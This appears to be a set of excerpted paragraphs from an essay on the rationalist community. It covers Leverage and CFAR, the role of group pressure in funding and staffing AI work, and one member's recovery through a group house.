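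Brennan says the wider community supports many people who are neurodivergent, traumatised or transgender, and fails many others. Rationalists who disapproved of Leverage made its staff defend it at parties, so the staff went to fewer parties and became more isolated. Brennan instead recommends staying friends with people in a worrying group and talking to them about ordinary things. CFAR, which also teaches people to change how they think, avoided the worst of Leverage's problems. It tried most of its new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help.

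Group pressure explains very little of the money used to found the AI companies. Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz were already rich, had other friends and other work, and could walk away. Small donors were mostly not under much pressure either, since most LessWrong members surveyed in 2024 had never been to a meetup. Group pressure may explain more about labour. People who believe only AI matters but lack the skills to work on it join any project that might help. Brennan describes some who drift from one small grant to the next, and others who end up in groups like Leverage.

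The same belief can also help people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got out of bed in the morning by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. The community helped him learn useful skills, become less depressed and build a more stable life. He now works as a programmer and gives some of his income to AI safety and global health charities.
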